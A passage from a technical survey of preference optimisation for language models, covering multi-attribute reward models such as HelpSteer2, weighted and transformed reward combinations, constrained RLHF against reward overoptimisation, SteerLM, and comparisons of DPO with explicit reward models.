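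More reference responses did help when the training responses came from the reference policy, because their quantiles spread over the whole range. At $\beta = 0.1$, training on these responses worked better than training on the stronger model's, even with fairly few reference responses. The highest scores overall came from training on the stronger model's responses at $\beta = 0.003$, a setting that Matrenok and colleagues consider too unstable for large training runs.

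Matrenok and colleagues also checked whether the trained policies favoured long answers. For DPO and SimPO, the implicit reward of a response rose with its length, but QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. ArmoRM had been trained to correct for length, and they suspect that this correction is lost when its scores are converted to preference labels. However, they measured this for Llama on Magpie-Air, where QRPO used a single reference response, which also reduces the score to a yes or no. The conversion to labels therefore can't fully explain the difference there.

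## Vector reward models and chosen reward levels

The methods so far train a policy on one score per response. A developer can't tell from that score whether a response lost points for a factual error or for rambling, so some reward models output several scores, one for each quality. Separate scores also make it natural to aim for a chosen level of some qualities instead of the maximum. For example, a developer might maximize accuracy but aim for moderate length, which most people prefer.

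### Five scores per response

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset that NVIDIA collected to train such a reward model. It contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last two scales describe style more than quality. On the verbosity scale, 4 means wordy and 2 means about average length for what the prompt asked.

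The reward model is a language model with an extra linear layer, which turns the network's state at the end of the response into five numbers. Training minimises the squared error between these numbers and the ratings $a_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(r_i(x,y) - a_i\big)^2\Big].$$

This is also regression, but it fits the reward model and leaves the policy untouched.

Annotators agreed more on some attributes than on others. Their weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79 for helpfulness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for both complexity and coherence. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so the five scores contain much less information than five independent scores would. Verbosity and helpfulness have a correlation of only 0.06.

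NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) argues that regression on several attributes separates real helpfulness from mere length better than pairwise ranking does. Its model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, scored 92.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. That was the best result at the time, but regression can't be the whole explanation. When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer2, it scored 88.8%. It scored only 66.1% when trained on the older HelpSteer dataset, which has the same five attributes but only one annotator per response. The quality of the ratings seems to matter more than the form of the loss.

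Ratings also have a fixed zero point, which comparisons lack, so scores can be compared across prompts, as Wang, Dong and colleagues point out. A desired verbosity of 2 therefore means the same thing for every prompt, to the extent that annotators use the scale consistently.

### One implicit reward for several scores

A policy has only one implicit reward per response, so it can't reproduce all five scores. If it matched the helpfulness scores, it would generally miss the others. A developer can combine the scores into one number, constrain the policy's average on each score, or write the desired scores into the prompt. With scores in the prompt, the policy has a separate implicit reward for each combination of scores requested.

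The usual way to combine scores is a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$. The exact solution from the first section then becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big),$$

and the target margin for a pair is $\sum_i w_i\big(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big)$. Every regression method described so far works with this sum unchanged.

For their 70-billion-parameter reward model, Wang, Dong and colleagues used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. They ranked ten responses to each prompt by the weighted score, trained with DPO on the best and the worst, and used the same score as the reward in PPO. They chose the weights by searching for the values that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench. For the RewardBench results, they added weights of 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Tuning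 the weights on the benchmark inflates the result, though probably only slightly, since five weights can't overfit nearly 3,000 comparisons by much.

A negative weight on verbosity is a crude way to get answers of moderate length. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with these scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Q | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| R | 3.1 | 0.2 |

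With weights of 1 and 0.3, P scores $3.5 + 1.17 = 4.67$ and Q scores $3.2 + 0.6 = 3.80$, so the long-winded P wins. If the second weight is −0.3 instead, Q beats P by 2.60 to 2.33, but the curt R wins with 3.04.

Changing the weights would not put Q first unless helpfulness counted against a response. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness, Q beats P only if the weight on verbosity is below −0.158, and beats R only if it is above −0.056. No weight meets both conditions. In a weighted sum, more verbosity is always better or always worse, which favours responses at one end of the verbosity scale. Q is in the middle, and it is not quite helpful enough to make up for that.

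### Multi-objective DPO

A developer may have preference labels for one attribute and reward models for the rest. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two in multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which aims for the same optimal policy as reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the attributes' rewards.

Suppose the labels concern attribute $k$. At the optimum, the policy's margin $m$ equals the weighted sum of all the reward gaps. Subtracting the known gaps and dividing by $w_k$ leaves the gap in attribute $k$, which the Bradley–Terry model links to the labels. The loss is therefore

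$$-\log\sigma\bigg(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[m - \sum_{i\neq k} w_i\big(r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\bigg).$$

The normalising constant cancels as in DPO. The sum over the other attributes resembles the offset in ODPO, except that it can be negative. Suppose the labels compare helpfulness, a second reward model scores harmlessness, and both weights are 0.5. Judges find one response more helpful 73% of the time, which corresponds to a helpfulness gap of 1, but that response scores 2 points lower on harmlessness. The ideal margin is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.5$, so the policy should move towards the less helpful response.

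This requires many labels per pair. With a single label, the ideal margin is infinite, as in DPO, and every gradient step pushes the policy towards the more helpful but more harmful response. The harmlessness score weakens this push, but no finite weight on the score can reverse it.

Zhou and colleagues also explain that MODPO can be used without preference data by generating random labels, which add a dummy objective with no effect on the optimum. If each response in a pair is labeled the winner equally often, the loss is smallest when $m$ equals the weighted gap in the other rewards, so MODPO with random labels is reward regression with a logistic loss.

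To serve people with different priorities, Zhou and colleagues train a separate policy for each of many weightings. In their experiments on safety and long-form question answering, MODPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on the weighted sum while using about a third of the compute.

### Diminishing returns above a reference level

In a weighted sum, a very high score on one attribute can make up for a bad score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reduce this effect by transforming each score before adding the scores together.

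They start by defining a good response as one that a judge would prefer to some reference response with reward $r^{\text{ref}}(x)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x))$. The policy they want is the reference policy conditioned on the response being good. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies each response's probability by its chance of being good, with an exponent of $1/\beta$ to control the strength. The exact solution multiplies it by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward that training uses. The two agree if $u$ is the logarithm of the chance of being good. For several attributes, that chance is a product if the judgements are independent, so the logarithms add up:

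$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Subtracting the reference reward also removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, which would otherwise distort any nonlinear transformation.

The transformed reward is nearly linear well below the reference level and nearly flat well above it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by 10, though a reader would hardly notice the difference between the responses and the reward model may not detect it reliably. Training on transformed scores multiplies this ratio by 1.01. In a second example, one response beats the reference for each of two attributes 90% of the time, and another beats one reference 45% of the time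 and the other 99% of the time. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed scores favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal in several variations, such as "I can't answer that".

For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model to estimate the 85th percentile of its rewards. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at several penalty strengths. The transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every distance from the starting model. Policies trained on the raw sum usually lost on either helpfulness or harmlessness, and got worse as they moved far from the starting model. One measure counted a response as helpful if it beat the starting model's 85th percentile, the same level the transformation uses as its target, so this measure probably favours the method somewhat.

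The reference level works as a soft floor. The policy gains little by going further above it, but loses nothing. This suits helpfulness and harmlessness, where too much does no damage, but not verbosity.

### Squared distance from a chosen level

To penalise scores on both sides of a level, a developer can use the squared distance from the desired scores $\ell_i$ as a negative reward:

$$s(x,y) = -\sum_i \alpha_i\big(r_i(x,y) - \ell_i\big)^2,$$

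where $\alpha_i$ sets the importance of each attribute. With desired levels of 3.5 for helpfulness and 2.0 for verbosity, and both $\alpha_i$ equal to 1, P gets $-(0^2 + 1.9^2) = -3.61$ and Q gets $-(0.3^2 + 0^2) = -0.09$.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 and 0.3 | 4.67 | 3.80 | 3.16 | P |
| Weights 1 and −0.3 | 2.33 | 2.60 | 3.04 | R |
| Log-sigmoid sum, reference levels 3.5 and 2.0 | −0.83 | −1.55 | −2.87 | P |
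| Squared distance from 3.5 and 2.0 | −3.61 | −0.09 | −3.40 | Q |

(The log-sigmoid row is only an illustration, because ratings from 0 to 4 aren't log odds.)

The result is again one number per response, so it can serve as a regression target. The target margin for Q over P is 3.52. At $\beta = 1$, a policy that meets this margin raises the ratio of Q's probability to P's to about 34 times its value under the reference. Both meanings of "target reward" apply here, since the chosen reward level determines the score each response should receive, and the policy learns to reproduce that score.

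*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) also treats HelpSteer2's attributes as levels to reach. It turns the dataset into a test of how well models can steer towards different combinations of scores, and matches by minimum Euclidean distance.

### Constraints on the average reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead choose reward levels to avoid overoptimization. A learned reward tracks true quality only up to a certain level, above which higher rewards go with worse text. They call this level the *proxy point* and train the policy to reach it without exceeding it.

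Moskovitz and colleagues run their experiments with GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations in which the model has to write the next line. They use two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the model's line matches the one a person wrote, counting synonyms as matches. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. Instead of using human judges, they average six automatic measures, three of overlap with the human text and three of diversity. They chose these measures so that pushing either reward too far would lower the average, and say they did not intend to model human preferences. The experiments can therefore show whether the method deals with a known proxy point, but not how often real reward models have one.

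The method has two phases:

1. Train policies with PPO on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and record both rewards and the evaluation score along the way. The score rises and then falls. Fit a smooth surface that predicts the score from the two rewards together, ignore regions with little data, and take the highest point as the pair of thresholds.
2. Train a new policy to stay as close as possible to the starting model while its average rewards reach the thresholds $\theta_i$.

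The two rewards are correlated, so the best pair of thresholds differs from the rewards' individual proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues used 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

The second phase is a constrained problem, which they solve with Lagrange multipliers $\lambda_i$:

$$\max_\pi \min_\lambda\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \theta_i\big).$$

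Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multipliers. If the average of a reward is below its threshold, its multiplier rises, which gives that reward more weight in the policy's training. If the average is above the threshold, the multiplier falls. With an equality constraint, the multiplier can become negative, and the policy is then trained to lower the reward.

For fixed multipliers, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\sum_i\lambda_i r_i)$, which is the weighted-sum solution with $\lambda_i$ in place of $w_i/\beta$. The constraint only changes how the developer finds the weights. In the toy case from the first section, requiring an expected reward of 1.534 gives a multiplier of 1, and requiring 1.798 gives a multiplier of 2, which is the same as setting $\beta = 0.5$. Many PPO programs already adjust $\beta$ to meet a constraint, raising it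 when the KL divergence exceeds a chosen limit.

Moskovitz and colleagues tried four versions against ordinary PPO, with five random seeds each:

| Method | What the policy aims for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum, with a KL penalty | Behind μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest squared distance from the thresholds | Behind μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum, with no reward above its threshold | Behind μ-PPO and ξ-PPO; unstable |
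| μ-PPO | Smallest KL, with every reward at or above its threshold | Nearly the best; intent rose past its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL, with every reward equal to its threshold | Slightly the best at the end |

The comparison looks fair on tuning, since PPO and PPO-SAT each got ten trial runs to find their best weights, as many as the search for thresholds needed. When PPO and ξ-PPO trained for three times as long with the same settings, ξ-PPO was more stable. Its multipliers keep adjusting during training, whereas PPO uses fixed weights that suit one length of training.

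Changing the thresholds by 10% in either direction made ξ-PPO worse. With lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With higher ones, the policy pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful, at the expense of the KL term. Thresholds taken from the joint surface also worked better than thresholds chosen separately for each reward.

Searching for thresholds over many runs takes a lot of training, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a version that adjusts them within a single run. It trains the model to a pair of thresholds, measures the evaluation score, and picks the next pair with the Nelder–Mead method, a standard search that doesn't need gradients. This run was twice as long as a normal one but needed far less training in total than searching over many runs, and it performed well. They caution that only a small range of threshold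 pairs was achievable in their setting, so the search may have started close to a good one. Every version needs some access to the true measure of quality.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) runs the method as a baseline with a language-model reward instead of the rule-based ones, which is closer to current practice. This version has only one reward, and it uses a separate "gold" reward model instead of human judges to locate the proxy point.

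### An average is not a level for each response

The constraints apply to the policy's average reward, so a policy can come close to meeting them even when many of its answers are far from the desired level. A policy that gives P, Q and R equal probability has an average verbosity of 2.03, almost exactly the desired 2.0, but two thirds of its answers are far too long or far too short. A constraint on average verbosity would leave this policy nearly unchanged.

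The squared distance doesn't have this weakness, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\theta)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\theta\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r).$$

The squared distance from the chosen level penalises both a wrong average and any spread around it. This helps with verbosity but can backfire when individual scores can't be near the level. In the DailyDialog experiments, the intent reward of a line is either 0 or 1, and the threshold is 0.48. The squared distance is therefore 0.23 for a line with the wrong intent and 0.27 for a line with the right one. If Moskovitz and colleagues applied PPO-SAT's reward to each line, as their formula suggests, it slightly favoured lines with the wrong intent. They attribute PPO-SAT's difficulties to choosing the weights $\alpha_i$, but this may also have contributed.

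A threshold on a pass rate should be treated as a constraint on the average, and a preference about length as a penalty on each response.

### Writing the desired scores into the prompt

Weights, thresholds and squared distances all fix the trade-off between rewards during training. If the prompt includes the desired scores $a$ instead, one policy $\pi(y|x,a)$ can cover many trade-offs, and users can change the scores after training.

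SteerLM, an earlier NVIDIA method, does this with supervised training. The reward model scores the responses in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. The policy then learns to produce each response given the prompt and the response's scores, with the loss $-\log\pi(y\,|\,x, r(x,y))$. Bad responses are useful too, since the policy learns them as examples of low scores. When using the trained policy, the developer includes in its input the scores a good answer would have.

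Nothing in this loss checks that new responses actually get the requested scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues address this in SteerLM 2.0. They turn the reward model's output into a probability $P(a|x,y)$ that the response has scores $a$, and apply Bayes' rule:

$$\pi^*(y|x,a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,P(a|x,y).$$

Conditioning on a score $a$ gives the exact solution with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of $\log P(a|x,y)$. The uncertainty around each predicted score is modeled with a Beta distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.4 points for a predicted verbosity of 2. If the distribution were normal with this standard deviation for every predicted score, the reward would be about $-3$ times the squared distance between the predicted and requested scores, plus a constant. Conditioning on a score is therefore close to training on the squared distance from it, with the requested score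 given in the prompt.

The policy is trained on ten sampled responses per prompt. Each response is assigned a target share of the group's total probability, and the loss is the KL divergence between these target shares and the policy's own. The shares sum to one within the group, so the normalising constant cancels again.

Wang, Dong and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 70B, using the same reward model throughout:

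| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Arena Hard (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 60.3 |
| DPO in rounds | 8.09 | 29.2 | 42.5 | 63.3 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 56.3 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 | 59.2 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 59.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 has the best result on MT-Bench, which the team also used to select checkpoints. On the other three benchmarks it is slightly below the model with only supervised training, though the differences are mostly within the margin of error. All four benchmarks test general quality at one setting of the requested scores, so they don't measure how closely the responses matched the requested verbosity, which is the purpose of choosing a reward level.

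Preference training can also use scores in the prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, define the reward for a goal $g$ as $-(g - r(x,y))^2$ and use it to relabel preference data. If two responses score 9 and 8, the first wins the comparison when the prompt asks for a score of 9, and the second wins when it asks for 8. Each pair becomes two, and DPO trains on both, so the policy no longer has to unlearn a good response just because a slightly better one exists.

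They report consistent gains over ordinary DPO with several models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in their ablations the larger dataset alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, DPO uses only the order of the two squared distances, not their size. With a goal of 9, it therefore favours the first response equally strongly whether the other scored 8 or 1.

The method extends to vectors. A request for (3.5, 3.9) would favour P over Q, and a request for (3.2, 2.0) would favour Q over P. But neither training example has the combination (3.5, 2.0), so a developer who requests it has to hope that the policy can generalise to it.

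### Who sets the levels

In most of this work, the developer sets the levels, usually as high as possible, so a method that can aim for any level mostly serves as another way of maximising reward. Zhang and colleagues always request the maximum score of 10 when using the model. *MetaAligner* (2024) includes a baseline, controllable DPO, that accepts a preset value for each objective, and the paper sets every value to 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. For SteerLM 2.0, Wang, Dong and colleagues request a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

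Complexity and verbosity are the exceptions. NVIDIA requested a 4 for both with the first HelpSteer dataset but a 2 with HelpSteer2, because HelpSteer2's responses are about three times as long and the lower setting produced better answers. The same number leads to different behaviour with different training data, so a user who picks a level needs to know what it means in the data used.

Default reward levels that are sensible overall can be wrong for a particular prompt. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness and a 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets a 3 and a 2. The full sentence is closer to NVIDIA's default levels even though it is rated less helpful. Its squared distance from them over all five attributes is 2, compared with 8 for "No". Wang, Nagpal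 and colleagues set the reference level separately for each prompt, based on what the starting model can already do. About 15% of that model's responses reach the 85th percentile for helpfulness, so that level is achievable, though perhaps not together with the level for harmlessness.

Reward levels that are achievable separately may not be achievable together. In the example with P, Q and R, a helpfulness of 3.5 requires always answering P, which gives a verbosity of 3.9. At an average verbosity of 2.0, the highest possible average helpfulness is 3.29, from mixing P and R. If a developer sets both 3.5 and 2.0 as constraints, no policy satisfies them and the exact multipliers grow without limit. Moskovitz and colleagues keep their multipliers within fixed bounds, so training continues, but the KL term loses most of its influence. In their single-run search, randomly chosen thresholds were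 often unachievable, so they started near the rewards of the untrained model and gave up on any pair of thresholds after an eighth of the training budget.

Minimizing the squared distance instead gives a compromise when the levels conflict, and the weights $\alpha_i$ determine which one. For example, Q has a smaller distance than P unless the developer weights helpfulness more than 40 times as heavily as verbosity. If every level is achievable in every response, the weights don't affect the optimum, because the best responses have a distance of zero. Putting scores in the prompt also leads to a compromise, but a less visible one, because the policy still answers an impossible request and the developer finds out that it was impossible only by scoring the answers.

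## What a separate reward model adds to the preference data

DPO works without a reward model, so a developer who trains one needs a reason to. The scores used in regression often come from a model fitted to preference pairs, and the developer could have trained the policy on those pairs directly. The case for the extra step rests on four claims:

1. A judgement records which response is better, but not by how much.
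2. A model fitted to many judgements can estimate how much.
3. This model ranks unfamiliar responses more accurately than the implicit reward of a policy trained on the same judgements.
4. The model can score responses that nobody has judged, including fresh ones from the current policy.

Fisch and colleagues add some practical advantages of a separate reward model. A developer can regularise it separately from the policy. It can also be much larger than the policy, because nobody needs it once training ends, whereas in DPO the policy is its own reward model. Scoring existing responses is much faster than generating new ones.

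The first claim is true, and a short calculation shows how much it matters. If one response beats another with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, then $N$ judgements of the pair determine the gap $\Delta$ with a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{N\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)}.$$

Estimating the reward gap between two responses with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 judgements if the true gap is 0, 20 if it is 1, and 600 if it is 5. Large gaps are hard to measure because the better response wins nearly every time.

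A reward model has to pool information across pairs, because nobody collects 600 judgements for each one. If polite answers beat curt ones in 73% of otherwise similar pairs, the model can learn that politeness adds about 1 point to the reward, even though each pair has only one label. But a policy trained with DPO also shares its weights across pairs, so its implicit reward can reflect the same pattern.

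### The same pairs, used twice

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general objection. A reward model is trained on the preference data, so its scores can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data do. Sampling new responses and scoring them doesn't add any either, because the scores are the model's extrapolations, not new human judgements.

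Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a reward model's scores and fine-tuning directly on preferences lead to the same policy under idealised conditions. The reward model must be able to represent exactly those rewards that some policy could express as its implicit reward, and both kinds of training must reach their optimum on the same data.

If training in two stages does better in practice, one of these conditions must not hold. The reward model may have been trained on other data or started from a larger pretrained network. Training may stop before either loss reaches its minimum. Or the functions that are easy to learn may differ between the two kinds of model.

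Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation of the last kind, which they call a generation–verification gap. For many tasks, recognising a good response is simpler than producing one. A few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn that a summary should be short and mention the main problem in a post, but a policy that writes such summaries is a far more complicated function. Reinforcement learning on a simple reward model searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a small subset of all possible policies. DPO searches all of them, so it needs more data to rule out the bad ones.

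In typical guarantees for preference learning, the error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, so narrowing the search reduces the data needed. This reduction comes from the developer's assumption that people's preferences follow a simple rule, not from any extra information in the labels. If they don't follow one, the narrower search can exclude the best policy.

### Whether explicit rewards generalise better

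Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the third claim directly in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies on the same pairs, then checked how often each ranked new pairs correctly. The two fitted the training data about equally well. On data from other distributions, the DPO policies' implicit rewards were less accurate than the ordinary reward models, by 3% on average and 7% at worst. Sun and colleagues cite this result, and Fisch and colleagues use it to justify distilling from an explicit reward model.

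The gap between explicit and implicit reward models is modest but puzzling, because the two can share the same network, data and loss. Razin and colleagues (2025) look for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal state at the end of the response, while the implicit reward is a sum over the probabilities of the individual tokens. When training raises the explicit reward of one response, it also raises the reward of responses with similar internal states, which often have similar meanings. The implicit reward depends much more on which tokens the responses have in common. A paraphrase of a good answer can therefore get a low implicit reward even when its explicit reward stays high.

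Their experiments support this account. Implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones when the test responses used different wording, but about as well or better when the subject matter changed. So the third claim holds for only some kinds of unfamiliar response.

Razin and colleagues also argue against the idea that implicit rewards are worse because the policy must learn to generate good responses to recognise them. A model can assign a higher probability to a correct answer than to an incorrect one without being likely to produce either. This counts against the simplest version of Swamy and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't refute their argument, which concerns how many policies the training data must rule out.

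A policy trained on a reward model's scores won't necessarily rank new responses well, even if the reward model does. If the developer distils the scores into the policy using only the original pairs, the policy still has to generalise from those scores to other responses through its own token probabilities. The policy probably has to train on responses outside the original pairs to benefit from the reward model's better generalisation, so the third claim matters mostly in combination with the fourth.

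### When one of the models cannot fit

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), Shi and colleagues consider cases where the reward model or the policy cannot represent everything it needs to. They find that RLHF, DPO or DPO on fresh samples can each perform best, depending on which model has this limitation.

The toy case with $\beta = 1$ shows why. Suppose the policy can't distinguish A from B, so their probabilities always stay in the ratio 5 to 3, and training can only move probability between C and the other two. Weighted in this ratio, the average reward of A and B is 1.375. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model therefore makes their implicit reward 1.375 higher than C's, which is the best this policy can do. Under DPO, the ideal margin over C depends on which pairs are in the data. It is 2 if they only compare B with C, and 1 if they only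 compare A with C. The loss in the objective is small in this example (1.206 instead of 1.213 for a margin of 2), but a real policy has to make many such compromises.

This advantage comes from sampling the policy's own responses, not from having a reward model. Regression on a fixed set of pairs has the same weakness as DPO, because a dataset that contains only B and C gives a target of 2 under either loss.

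If the reward model can't distinguish A from B but the policy can, the reward model gives both the same score, and reinforcement learning leaves the ratio at 5 to 3. With DPO, the policy learns from the comparisons of A with B that B is better. A small or badly trained reward model can thus discard information that a more capable policy could have used.

Shi and colleagues also consider limited data. They construct a case in which the true reward depends on only a few features, and prove that RLHF then needs far fewer samples than DPO to learn a useful reward. This fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation, but a constructed case can't show how often real preferences have this structure.

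### Ratings from outside the pairs

The information objection doesn't apply when the scores come from a source other than the preference labels. For example, the UltraFeedback dataset includes numerical ratings by GPT-4, which contain information that the labels lack. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask how much using such ratings can improve on DPO.

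Their first method, RDPO, assumes that the reward to maximise is a weighted sum of the reward behind the labels and the rating $\hat r$. Repeating DPO's derivation with this sum gives

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big),$$

where a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. This is the ODPO loss with an offset proportional to the rating gap, reached by a different route. Their second method, ML-RDPO, treats each rating gap as the true gap plus normally distributed noise with variance $v$. Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss plus a regression term:

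$$-\log\sigma(m) + \frac{\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - m\big)^2}{2v}.$$

ML-RDPO also works if some pairs have no ratings, because the developer can leave out the second term for those pairs.

The theory matches the calculation about counting judgements. The squared-error term in DPO's guarantee contains a factor of $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, so the number of labels required grows exponentially as the possible gaps between rewards grow. ML-RDPO's guarantee depends only polynomially on $R$ when the ratings are unbiased. RDPO's guarantee depends on the smaller of the DPO error and the rating error, so in theory even bad ratings do no harm. However, this requires setting $\beta_1$ according to the ratio of the two errors, which developers don't know, so they have to tune $\beta_1$.

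Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO was the best method in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO was best in two others but was less consistent. When they swapped the ratings of the two responses in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's performance barely dropped at $\beta_1 = 0.1$ but fell quickly at $\beta_1 = 0.025$. ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when only half of the data had ratings.

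The baselines make these gains hard to interpret. On Zephyr-7B, the model used for tuning, RDPO's win rate on AlpacaEval was 23.4% at $\beta_1 = 0.1$ but only 11.7% at $\beta_1 = 1$, where the ratings have little influence and the loss is close to DPO. The untrained starting model scored 15.1%, so a loss close to DPO made it worse. This suggests that the shared settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$) didn't suit DPO. RDPO also applies a weaker penalty than DPO at the same $\beta$. If the ratings equal the true rewards, RDPO's optimal policy at $\beta = \beta_1 = 0.1$ is the same as DPO's at $\beta = 0.05$.

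ML-RDPO performed best at $v = 0.01$, where the regression term dominates. For a pair with a rating gap of 1, the loss is smallest at a margin of 1.003, so the preference label barely affects the target. Plain distillation has almost the same target but did worse. Viano and colleagues trained distillation at a tenth of ML-RDPO's learning rate because it gave better results, so the difference probably comes more from optimisation than from combining two kinds of feedback.

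How much to trust the ratings also seems to depend on the policy. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the best $\beta_1$ was 0.005, one-twentieth of the best value for the larger models. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't predict this.

The gap between two ratings doesn't show how good either answer is. A gap of 1 could separate two excellent answers or two terrible ones, and a developer would presumably want the policy to imitate both excellent answers and avoid both terrible ones. Viano and colleagues leave the use of individual ratings as an open problem. Single-response methods such as QRPO address this problem by giving each response its own target.

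### Changing only the loss

Most comparisons between DPO and methods with a reward model change several things at once. The reward model may add information from outside the preference data, the loss may use the size of the reward gaps between responses, and the policy may train on fresh responses. A few experiments hold some of these fixed.

Fisch and colleagues come closest to testing the information objection. Their distillation method fits a reward model to the preference pairs, then trains the policy on the same pairs. As the objection predicts, distillation and DPO performed equally well on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons, and the rest were ties.

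A version with an ensemble of reward models beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%. Distinguishing a difference of this size from chance would take roughly 4,700 comparisons. This version also adds a penalty that makes the policy more cautious, so it differs from DPO in more than the loss. Against the starting model, win rates were similar, at 65.8% for the ensemble, 65.6% for distillation and 64.2% for DPO. Distillation clearly beat DPO in another experiment, where Fisch and colleagues deliberately skewed the preference labels towards shorter responses.

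Sun and colleagues used NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B reward model as the true measure of quality, so its scores were correct by definition. They first trained Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers. For each of 120,000 other prompts, they sampled several responses from the resulting model and paired the highest-scoring one with a random one. DPO used only which response was better, while RPO also used the exact scores. Sun and colleagues then used the same reward model to compare each trained policy with its starting model on 1,024 new prompts.

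| Loss | Responses | Source of the labels or scores | Win rate, 8B (%) | Win rate, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | fixed pairs | true judge | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| RPO, logistic | fixed pairs | true judge | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO, squared | fixed pairs | true judge | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO, logistic | fresh | true judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| RPO, squared | fresh | true judge | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| RPO, logistic | fresh | learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |
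| RPO, squared | fresh | learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.6 |

(The 8B results are averages over three runs, and the 70B results come from single runs. The runs with fresh responses used four per prompt instead of two, but going from two to four made little difference on fixed data.)

On fixed pairs, exact scores brought no benefit over preference labels, and the squared loss did clearly worse. One reason may be that the highest-scoring response was usually much better than a random one, so the labels alone already gave a useful training signal. Another may be that Sun and colleagues tuned the scale of the targets over a range that included values where logistic RPO is nearly the same as DPO. The result still somewhat weakens the argument that DPO's main defect is ignoring the size of the gaps between scores.

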